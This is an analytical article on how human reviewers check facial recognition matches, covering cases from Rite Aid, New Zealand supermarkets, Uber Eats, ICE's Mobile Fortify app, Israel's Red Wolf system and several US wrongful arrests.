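Rite Aid's employees caught some of the software's mistakes, but after an employee in Los Angeles rejected a match, the system could still flag the next customer who resembled the same picture. Rite Aid could have suspended any entry whose matches staff had rejected several times. It could also have checked automatically whether one person had been matched at stores too far apart to travel between in the time available, which would have given reviewers information independent of the facial match.

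Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also more likely to have low similarity scores than alerts in mainly white areas. Staff generally did not see the scores, and Carragher and Hancock's experiments suggest that showing staff the scores might not have helped. But the company could have used the scores to choose a stricter threshold. The company also exposed Black and Asian people to more searches. White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80 per cent of all its stores, but only about 40 per cent of its stores using facial recognition.

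Besides the five-year ban, the FTC settlement requires Rite Aid to delete the pictures it collected and any algorithms built from them. If it uses a biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to the database and when it acts against them because of a result. It must also investigate complaints, answer them in writing, and stop using any system whose risks it can't control. These terms went on the court record in February 2024 in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Notice is particularly important because Rite Aid had told staff not to reveal that it used facial recognition, so customers might not have known there was a match to dispute.

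### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, tried live facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. Each store had its own watchlist, limited to people it linked to serious incidents there, and staff could not add anyone under 18. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the cameras made almost 226 million scans, including many repeat scans of the same shoppers. The scans produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them (69 per cent).

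The Office of the Privacy Commissioner reports that the threshold was 90 per cent at first and later rose to 92.5 per cent. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the current setting as 93 per cent and calls it an "accuracy level", but it is a similarity score and doesn't measure how often matches are correct. Every alert in the trial scored at least 90 per cent, yet staff left nearly a third unconfirmed.

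The number of wrong matches that got past staff is harder to establish. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that about half of all alerts led staff to approach someone, which would be about 870 approaches. In its early results, Foodstuffs North Island acknowledged one misidentification and four cases in which staff established who the customer was after talking to them. Consumer NZ objected in *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* that those four were misidentifications too. After the inquiry, RNZ's *New Zealand* (2025) reported that staff had approached nine people in error and asked two of them to leave.

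*Guest post*, an article by Sagen that criticizes the trial, quotes higher figures from the inquiry's full report. In up to 13 cases, staff either approached someone without the required two-person check or later found they had the wrong person. In another 104, their notes left unclear whether the match was right, whether they had approached the person, or both.

| What counts as an error | Number | Share of about 870 approaches |
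|---|---:|---:|
| Foodstuffs' first count | 1 | 0.1% |
| Consumer NZ's count | 5 | 0.6% |
| People approached in error, after the inquiry | 9 | 1% |
| Failures of the checking process, at most | 13 | 1.5% |
| Those failures plus every unclear record | 117 | 13% |

Sagen later calls all 117 failures, which goes too far, because an incomplete note doesn't show that staff stopped the wrong person. The last row is a worst case. But she is right that nobody can be confident in the lower figures when the records are this poor.

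### What the second reviewer added

If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and staff wrongly approached only nine people, they caught about 98 per cent of the false alerts, compared with at most 53 per cent for London officers in the early police trials. But this figure depends heavily on the staff's own judgement. If they confirmed a false match and the customer left without arguing, the store would probably have recorded the match as correct.

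There are still reasons to expect supermarket staff to do better than those officers. The staff were looking for people who had caused trouble in their own store, and some might remember them. A shopper also usually stays long enough for a proper check. A short local watchlist is less likely to contain a lookalike than Rite Aid's much larger one, and it avoids alerts in Los Angeles for someone last seen in the Bronx.

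Foodstuffs' rule that both employees must agree also avoids the problem in London, where one reviewer's approval was often enough for a stop. But the second employee may simply agree with the first, since volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study were swayed about as much by another person's verdict as by a computer's. The rule would be stronger if each employee recorded an answer before hearing the other's.

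The second reviewer can't make up for a poor watchlist image either. Sagen cites the inquiry's finding that Foodstuffs' failure to check for low-quality images was one of four factors in a serious misidentification. In April 2024, a Māori woman said staff had wrongly identified her as a shoplifter. IAPP's *Alleged bias observed in NZ retailer's facial recognition program* (2024) quotes Karaitiana Taiuru, a member of a Māori advisory panel on artificial intelligence, as saying the human double-check had failed in her case.

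Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that after two harmful misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold and changed its watchlist images, training and process for checking alerts. No further harmful incidents followed. This is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to rule out luck, and the company changed too much at once to show which measure worked. The earlier results on thresholds suggest that the higher threshold may have helped.

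### Less crime, more approaches

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs, estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm, such as assaults and verbal abuse, by about 16 per cent, preventing about 100 incidents. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people the system had flagged. In its 2026 assessment, Foodstuffs cites a later Scarlatti estimate that 369 serious incidents were avoided between the start of the trial and July 2026, a reduction of 13 per cent.

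These estimates are less certain than those from a randomised trial would be. Scarlatti had planned to compare the stores with others that did not use the system, but Sagen reports that the comparison stores stopped supplying data regularly. The evaluation ended up relying on a non-random comparison of changes over time, which makes it harder to separate the cameras' effect from the effects of other changes in the stores.

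According to Sagen, the evaluator thought facial recognition most likely increased false approaches, simply because staff approached more people. The increase in approaches also partly explains the system's benefits.

The Commissioner accepted that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, but urged caution because the developers lacked training data for New Zealand's population. He could not be sure that they had dealt with bias against Māori and Pacific people, so he made human checks a condition of using the technology.

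### A correct alert and the wrong customer

In February 2026, staff escorted Warren Rajah out of a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, south London. The store used facial recognition from Facewatch. Sainsbury's apologised, but told LBC that the technology was not at fault and that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch also blamed human error and said that Rajah was not on its database.

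Rajah's absence from the database doesn't rule out a software error, because the software can falsely match someone who isn't on it. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports a more useful statement from Facewatch, which found "no incidents or alerts associated with" Rajah. If that is correct, the camera flagged somebody else and staff confused the two men. This is the most likely explanation, but it comes from companies with an interest in defending the system. The live picture from the alert could settle the matter by showing whether the camera flagged Rajah or another customer.

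Staff can approach the wrong customer even after two reviewers have correctly confirmed a match. The reviewers check whether the person on camera is the person on the watchlist. An employee then has to find that person in the shop, which requires another comparison of faces, perhaps from memory. To prevent a mistake, the employee could compare the customer's face and clothes with the live picture before speaking to them.

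Sainsbury's gave a similar explanation when staff at its East Dulwich store wrongly ejected Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, on 6 August 2026. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports that the company blamed employees for mishandling a valid alert and temporarily suspended the system at that store. The company also said that the system was 99.98 per cent accurate and that a trained manager had to review each potential match, but neither helps if staff lose track of whom the alert was about.

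Both customers learned what had happened only after being removed. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself before it told him that he was not on its database, according to Newswav.

### Account checks and review on appeal

Some companies use facial recognition to decide whether someone can work. A delivery app, for instance, may compare a courier's selfie with a stored photograph to verify that the account holder is doing the job. The main danger for an honest worker is a missed match. If the app, unlike a border gate, offers human review only on appeal, the courier may be unable to earn anything until someone answers the appeal.

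Frequent checks make even a small error rate important. Suppose software wrongly rejects a genuine courier once in 200 checks, and the courier takes one check on each of 250 working days a year. If the errors are independent, the courier has a 71 per cent chance of at least one wrong rejection in a year. On the same assumption, the chance of three given checks all failing is one in eight million, so a company might treat a run of failures as strong evidence that someone else is using the account.

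Several mismatches may be little more informative than one, because the errors are not independent. Each check uses the same algorithm, usually with the same stored photograph, so a courier whose face the software handles badly may fail repeatedly.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began working for Uber Eats in England in November 2019. The app later asked him for selfies more often, and in 2021 Uber told him it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches", according to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. He brought a discrimination claim with funding from a union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Both were concerned that automated checks could permanently deprive a courier of income. Personnel Today reports that Uber had not told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective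 way to challenge it.

Uber said that its identity check included "robust human review" so that the company did not make decisions about people's livelihoods without oversight. It also denied that automated face verification was the reason for what it called the driver's temporary loss of access, according to The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*. The two sides settled in March 2024, before the final hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was racially biased (BCLP, 2024) or tested the quality of Uber's human review.

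Even a genuine review can repeat the software's error if the reviewer sees only the rejected selfie and the stored photograph. A courier's appeal is likely to involve two photographs of the same person that are hard to match, and Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers often rejected such pairs. A short video call in which the courier holds up an identity document would give the reviewer new evidence. If the company made the call before closing the account, a genuine courier would also avoid losing income.

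## Official records of government identity checks

When a government uses facial recognition to check someone's identity, a mistake can get that person detained before they can appeal. At airports, officers mostly step in when the software fails to find a match, which protects honest travellers. US immigration officers now use the same border system on the street, where a false match can do more harm than a missed one. Published accounts of that process describe a fallback for missed matches but none for false ones.

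### Border gates and their supervisors

Officers normally deal only with the travellers an automated gate refuses, so an impostor has to fool only the software. Frontex's limit on accepting mismatched faces is 0.1 per cent, but an impostor may have a better chance than that, because impostors can choose the passport of someone who looks like them.

The officer supervising the gates could in principle catch them, but may have too little time. If one officer watches six gates and each admits a traveller every 15 seconds, the officer has 2.5 seconds per traveller and no time for the people the gates refuse. Carragher and Hancock's hurried volunteers took more than twice as long to judge a pair of faces. An officer in this position might notice two people squeezing through together, but can't compare every face with a passport photograph.

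Officers have a larger role at US passport desks. The civil liberties group ACLU has published undated, heavily redacted instructions for officers of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. The officer photographs the traveller, reviews the results and retakes the picture if necessary. If the photographs match, the officer presses "Done" and continues the inspection. Referring the traveller to a second inspection takes several steps. An officer decides every case, but apparently after seeing the system's results, and approval is quicker than referral.

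CBP uses a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service for people leaving the country. *Traveler Verification Service*, a privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, describes an earlier departure system in which a CBP officer responded to a failed face match by taking a non-citizen's fingerprints and searching a government database, or by carrying out an inspection instead. Fingerprints are a good fallback because they give the officer evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

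Automation also changes how officers spend their time. Papers, Please! (2026), a campaign group that opposes the cameras, obtained emails from San Francisco airport about its decision to pay for departure cameras connected to the service. The airport wanted to free CBP officers from photographing passengers so they could do other work.

### What Mobile Fortify does

In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, had begun using CBP's system away from the border. Its officers search for faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, a leaked email told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The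 project also summarises a WIRED report that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026.

Much of what is known about the app comes from a February 2025 DHS privacy document, which Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes in detail. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints with the same phone and search the government's largest biometric database for a match.

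The app can return a name, a date of birth, an immigration file number and family relationships. It can also show a "possible" citizenship status and whether the person may have overstayed a visa. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the department's AI systems, adds that officers can photograph identity documents and the software extracts the text for further checks.

The privacy document states that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline" the scan, and officers give no privacy notice when they take the picture. CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, including those that produce no match and those of US citizens. The app also attaches the location of the encounter. By comparison, the agency that screens airline passengers says it deletes US citizens' facial recognition data after 24 hours, according to ACLU of Wisconsin.

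Fingerprints are better evidence of identity than a photograph taken on the street, but the document describes them as the next step only when the face search finds nothing. A false match can therefore end the process before fingerprints would expose the error. An officer could presumably take fingerprints anyway, but would need a reason to doubt the match.

### Identification presented as verification

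DHS's inventory lists the app's purpose as "confirming individuals' identities in the field". WIRED reported in February 2026 that the app can't verify who people are. It performs identification instead, comparing a face with many stored images and returning, in the inventory's words, "possible matches".

The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If the software searches 1.2 billion images of other people, the chance of at least one false match is about 70 per cent by the formula given earlier, even with a false match rate of one in a billion. The real chance could be much lower, partly because one person may have many images on file and a search may cover only some of the databases, but DHS would need to publish tests of complete searches to show that.

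If someone's photograph is in none of the databases, any match the software returns is to the wrong person. At an airport, officers can compare the name it returns with the one on the passport or passenger list and notice if they differ. An officer in a car park may have only the person's own word to check the match against.

DHS first confirmed in January 2026 that the Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology, as Biometric Update reported in *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. An NEC algorithm did very well in the NIST tests described earlier, but those results don't establish how the software performs on a phone picture of a frightened person in bad light. In its inventory entry, ICE states that it did not train, test or evaluate the models, and refers readers to CBP for details.

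### The claim that a match is "definitive"

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials called an apparent match in the agency's facial recognition app a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a non-citizen. 404 Media quotes his account in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

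This is a congressman's report of what officials told lawmakers, and the public passages of the privacy document and the inventory contain no such rule. When 404 Media reported in October 2025 that agents were scanning people in public, DHS replied that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That reply neither supports nor contradicts the congressman's account.

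Civil liberties groups have repeated the claim in a letter to DHS, quoted by EFF, which says agents "apparently" have discretion to treat a match as definitive despite contrary evidence. The letter may well rest on the same account, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Biometric Update cites separate reports that agents sometimes treated a match as definitive even after people had shown proof of citizenship. Those reports suggest that some agents behaved as the congressman described, but not that ICE had instructed them to.

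If ICE does have such a rule, it is hard to defend. Officers have a fair reason to be cautious about a birth certificate, since it has no photograph and could belong to someone else. But a face match can't show that a person is carrying someone else's certificate. If the software has picked the wrong person, the immigration record on the screen is a stranger's and has no bearing on the certificate.

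A correct match can also mislead, because knowing who someone is does not establish their immigration status. Someone who entered on a visa and later became a citizen may still have an outdated record. Similarly, London police correctly identified a man whose case the courts had already dealt with. Comparing the two photographs more closely would not reveal either error, but a document might.

### Two searches for one woman

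Sworn testimony from Oregon provides a rare account of officers using the app. On 30 October 2025, an ICE team in the town of Woodburn watched a man get into a white van and ran its number plate. They concluded that the registered owner was on a target list, then followed the van without confirming who was driving. The people they detained included a woman identified in court records as M-J-M-A-.

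An officer photographed a woman and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. According to the court's account, reported in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the app returned a "similar person" and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that both names were wrong, drawing on testimony from a CBP official.

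Two different names for one woman mean that at least one result was wrong, which an officer can see without any skill in comparing faces. The app could run the same test automatically by asking for two photographs and withholding a name if the results differ. Matching results would be less conclusive because the software can make the same mistake more than once, as may happen when a courier fails several selfie checks.

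Officers had already followed the van and detained her when they ran the searches, so the app did not cause the stop. They still did not let her go after getting two inconsistent results. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. She was released in November after her lawyers challenged her detention. She is one of the five people in OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025).

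Pressure to make arrests may have contributed. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The officers also used another app, Elite, to find areas with many people who had an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, including by people who had since become citizens. An officer said Elite's leads were generally inaccurate. Officers had already chosen the place and the vehicle using weak information before they checked anyone's face, and the facial recognition app gave them another reason for suspicion.

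### What the Oregon court ordered

On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai explained why he had granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. He said an image search could not definitively establish who M-J-M-A- was and that nothing short of fingerprinting would. His statement is strong evidence against calling a match definitive, although he was describing this arrest and not ruling on the app's accuracy.

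The order in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* bars ICE from making a civil immigration arrest in Oregon without a warrant unless the agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. ICE must also report on such arrests every 30 days. Officers can still use the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify, but even a perfect match doesn't show whether someone is likely to escape.

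Courthouse News reports that ICE denies the arrests were part of a policy or pattern. Its lawyers also argued that a January memo resolved the problem by telling agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape each time. Judge Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents had been doing.

ICE appealed in April. Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that the court had certified the case as a class action, which allows one order to protect everyone affected by the practice. ICE appealed that decision too, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*. Public Citizen, which is helping to represent the people arrested, asked the appeals court to dismiss the second appeal because ICE had not sought the required permission.

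### Safeguards still in progress

DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as a "high-impact" use of AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that, under federal rules, this means the app's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other serious effects. That classification is hard to reconcile with treating a match as one lead among many. In 2024, DHS had joined in advising police never to use a match as the sole basis for identifying someone, but an officer can follow that advice and still rely mainly on the app.

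ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. When DHS published its inventory eight months later, ICE still listed all the main safeguards as "in progress", including testing before deployment, operator training, an independent review and an appeal process. MeriTalk reports that DHS had not yet developed an appropriate fail-safe to limit the risk of significant harm. ICE may have finished some of this work since, but officers had already searched for many thousands of faces before the safeguards were complete.

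An appeal process would be of limited use to someone in handcuffs. A fail-safe would help more if it required fingerprints whenever the person disputed the match or produced a document that contradicted it. The officer's phone already has the technology for this. Fingerprints won't identify someone who has none on file, but they could show that the person is not the one in the record.

Privacy reviews did little to delay Mobile Fortify. In the February 2025 document, CBP and ICE privacy officers found that the app required a privacy impact assessment. ICE did not publish one specific to the app and pointed instead to a 2019 assessment of another database, which, Biometric Update notes, discusses biometrics only for people ICE already knows. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) complained about the missing assessment, and two months earlier nine Democratic senators had asked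 ICE to stop using the app. WIRED found that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

Even a completed risk assessment may not stay public. According to FedScoop, CBP later decided that a self-service identity app for travellers was not high-impact, gave no justification, and erased the risk management entries it had filled in. Without those entries, it is harder for outsiders to check whether the decision was reasonable.

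DHS plans to use the technology more widely. In February 2026, WIRED reported that the department wanted a single system for searching faces, fingerprints and irises across its agencies, partly to support detention and removal. Its 2027 budget plan includes prototype smart glasses to identify people who are in the country illegally, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*. Glasses could remove the brief moment officers have to consider whether a search is justified while they take out a phone and point it at someone.

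### Versions for local police

Some local police forces have agreements with ICE, known as 287(g) agreements, that let their officers enforce immigration law. CBP launched an app for these forces called Mobile Identify, which 404 Media reported on in November 2025. After scanning a face, the app shows the officer an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go.

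If officers see only that instruction, they have less information for checking a match than an ICE agent does. An agent who gets a name can ask for a date of birth or look at a driving licence. A local officer told to call ICE can't see whose record the software has found, so they can't check it against a licence. The call might provide a second review, but only if the person who answers compares the photographs or asks for new evidence. Otherwise, the officer and the person at ICE may each assume that the other has checked.

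Few details are available about who uses the app. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, says the app had disappeared from Google's app store by February and that it was unclear which departments, if any, had it.

ICE also has a tool for local officers called the Task Force Module. A privacy document gives its launch date as 24 September 2025, though in June 2026 Biometric Update was still describing a plan to give it to police. The outlet thinks the tool is probably Mobile Fortify under another name and says more than 1,000 state and local agencies could receive it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says it is unclear how those agencies would train their officers, whether anyone could audit the data and whether a person could challenge a wrong match.

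### Red Wolf in Hebron

Instructions from facial recognition software to let someone go or hold them also change a soldier's job at a checkpoint. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a system the Israeli military used at checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Cameras scan Palestinians' faces without their consent, and the software compares them with databases that contain only Palestinians, then signals to the soldier whether the person may pass. Amnesty relied largely on residents' experiences and soldiers' testimony, which can show how soldiers used the system but not how often it was wrong.

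The Israeli military responded that it carries out necessary security operations while making significant efforts to limit harm to Palestinians' daily lives. It would not discuss its operational and intelligence capabilities, so it did not address Amnesty's description of the system.

According to Amnesty, Red Wolf denies passage in Hebron to anyone who has no entry in its databases, even if they are on their way home. If the software at an airport gate fails to recognise a traveller, they can still show an officer a passport, and if Mobile Fortify fails to recognise a face, it goes on to a fingerprint search.

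A soldier who sees the same residents every day may know that a facial recognition system is wrong to refuse one of them. Without the system's signal, the soldier would only have to decide whether to let a familiar person through. Overruling a refusal means taking the blame if something goes wrong, while obeying it carries little personal risk.

One Israeli commander said soldiers in Hebron also had the task of training Red Wolf until it could recognise faces without their help. Their corrections improved the system, which would make soldiers who knew the residents less necessary. At Rite Aid, by contrast, staff could reject a false match repeatedly without changing anything.

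## Case reports of wrongful arrest after database searches

Many American police departments tell detectives to treat a match from a database search as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. But in the known wrongful arrests, detectives usually compared the photographs themselves or showed a witness a line-up, and both checks can repeat the software's mistake.

### What the Washington Post found in police records

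The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) drew on government contracts, news stories and public records requests to identify 75 police departments that used facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to an arrest, but the records from 17 had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

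The 65 per cent figure is the share of these departments that had made such arrests, not the share of arrests made this way. The 23 departments were also not a random sample. Most police departments don't have to report that they use facial recognition, few keep records of it, and 35 of the 75 shared none. If every department with thin records had always found other evidence, the share among the 40 would fall to 38 per cent. If none had always done so, it would rise to 80 per cent. The review is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but not of how often it happened.

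Police who arrest someone without other evidence may still have the right person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open. The reporters also identified eight people across the country whom police had wrongfully arrested. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that police did not check alibis in six of those eight cases, did not collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

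In one of the eight cases, the software correctly identified the man in the video. Miami police used it on a bank's security footage and arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The bank's investigator had sent them the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Police could have caught the mistake by checking the time of the transaction, but not by comparing faces.

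The best-known early case is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes how officers took him away in front of his family and held him overnight before showing him the surveillance images. A trained examiner working for the state of Michigan had picked his photograph from hundreds returned by the software. She later testified that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair. The similarities may have been real, but the software had selected Williams for looking like the thief, so they were weaker evidence than she seems to have thought. A single clear difference would have been more informative.

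### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from banks. A facial recognition search matched her to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

It is unclear who ran the search. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said his department did not "possess" facial recognition but could use federal systems. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who also worked on the case, had tested a search engine from Clearview AI in 2021.

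The officer in charge compared the woman in the video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, and apparently approved the arrest on that basis. The photographs of Lipps all showed the same face, so they were not separate pieces of evidence, though they may have looked that way. They could help confirm what she looked like, but not that she had been in Fargo.

Fargo police then used the match as the basis for an affidavit, a sworn statement of the grounds for an arrest. It is unclear whether they told the judge that software had produced the identification. Zibolski pointed out that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found probable cause. That review could have caught a weak argument, but prosecutors who relied on the same match had no independent evidence of who the woman was.

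US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She was held for 108 days in Tennessee, then in North Dakota until her release on Christmas Eve. Biometric Update variously gives the length of her detention as four, five and six months. The four-month figure is for Tennessee alone and is rounded up. Her whole detention lasted between 146 and 176 days, depending on the day in July she was arrested, so "five months" is a fair summary and "six months" is rounded up.

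Extradition, the transfer of a prisoner to the state that wants them, did little to expose the mistake. A court handling an extradition generally checks whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, as Lipps was, not whether that person committed the crime.

Lipps's bank records eventually cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the bank fraud in Fargo. Her lawyer got the records by asking her for them, and detectives could presumably have obtained them before the arrest. Lipps lost her house, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail. Zibolski said police did not want to see anyone held unnecessarily, but that "the system isn't perfect". Prosecutors can still refile the charges if they find more evidence.

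### Jalil Richardson and the same sheriff's office

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then discovered it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran security footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina.

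Investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, which draws on reporting by the local station Action News Jax, found no other investigative step linking Richardson to the sale. It is unclear what investigators told the judge about the search. Time cards from Richardson's job showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He nevertheless spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

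The "85 percent" was a similarity score, not a probability. In an earlier case that ended in a wrongful arrest, a search by the same sheriff's office had produced a score of 93 per cent. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The city's own police sent pictures of him to neighbouring agencies, and the sheriff's office searched for his face in a statewide database called FACES. The search returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

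The evidence in Dillon's case comes mostly from his lawsuit, so it remains unproven. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that police let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the search image came from photos the officer at the restaurant took of the security footage with his phone. The man's face in the photos was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

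Police also had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager recognised the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours' drive away. A search of number-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the area. According to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), Dillon told an officer by phone that he had a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police arrested him eight months later. The man at the restaurant had been collecting an order placed in advance, so a payment record might have identified him, but the lawsuit alleges that police never asked for one.

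The sheriff's office declined to comment on Dillon's lawsuit. Asked about Richardson, it called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was wrong to assume that the match was the deciding factor in his arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered him a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office, and that there had "better be a lot more".

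The reply may be accurate, since investigators could have given the line-up more weight than the score. But they put Richardson's photograph in the line-up because of the match, and no other evidence made public connected a man in Charlotte with that car park. The line-up could therefore strengthen the case only if it could reveal a mistaken match.

### How a false match contaminates a line-up

In an ordinary photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. They choose people who resemble the suspect so that the suspect does not stand out. This works reasonably well when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a tip.

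A facial recognition search changes the comparison a witness makes in a lineup, because the software finds a suspect who resembles the offender, while police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. If the offender and the suspect share heavy eyebrows and a narrow chin, one filler may have only the eyebrows and another only the chin. A witness who picks the closest face will tend to pick the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that many people may be unable to distinguish the lookalike from the offender: "Of course they're going to pick him."

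A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when the suspect closely resembles the offender. Suppose, for illustration, that a witness would pick the real offender 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent suspect in an ordinary line-up 10 per cent of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by six. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 per cent of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A detective who doesn't allow for this will greatly overestimate the strength of the identification.

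Asking a second witness, as investigators did in Richardson's case, doesn't remove the problem, because an innocent lookalike would resemble the offender to any witness. Police could instead choose fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does, perhaps from the same candidate list, provided they had established that those people were innocent. The suspect would then stand out less, but a witness would still struggle to tell several lookalikes apart.

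Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, say contaminated line-ups contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least seven people. One was Christopher Gatlin, whom police in St. Louis suspected of beating a security guard on a train platform. The search image showed a hooded man with a surgical mask covering part of his face. The guard, Michael Feldman, had a brain injury from the attack and had told police he remembered almost nothing.

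Eight months after the attack, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. When the detectives did not immediately accept this, he said he was unsure which of the two it was. One detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. When Feldman picked Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched the recording of the line-up and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

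In this case, the witness initially contradicted the software's match, and the detectives steered him back towards it. Better fillers would not have prevented that. Police had brought along an officer who didn't know which photograph showed the suspect to guard against such steering, and this might have worked if the detective had not interfered.

Even someone who knows the suspect can wrongly confirm an identification under pressure. In 2022, Maryland police pressed a probation officer to confirm that Alonzo Sawyer was the man who had assaulted a bus driver, then arrested Sawyer. The probation officer retracted his statement after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

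### Evidence outside the face

Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is usually a better test of a match. The table shows what such evidence was available in seven other cases. The information comes mostly from Yu and Wessler's account, but the details of Randal Quran Reid's arrest come from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

| Person arrested | Police who made the identification or arrest | Evidence that did not fit |
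|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | He had tattoos covering his arms |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Three Maryland counties | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma |
| Randal Quran Reid, 2022 | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Phone records placed him in Georgia |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
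| Jason Killinger, 2023 | Reno, Nevada | He carried photo ID in a different name |
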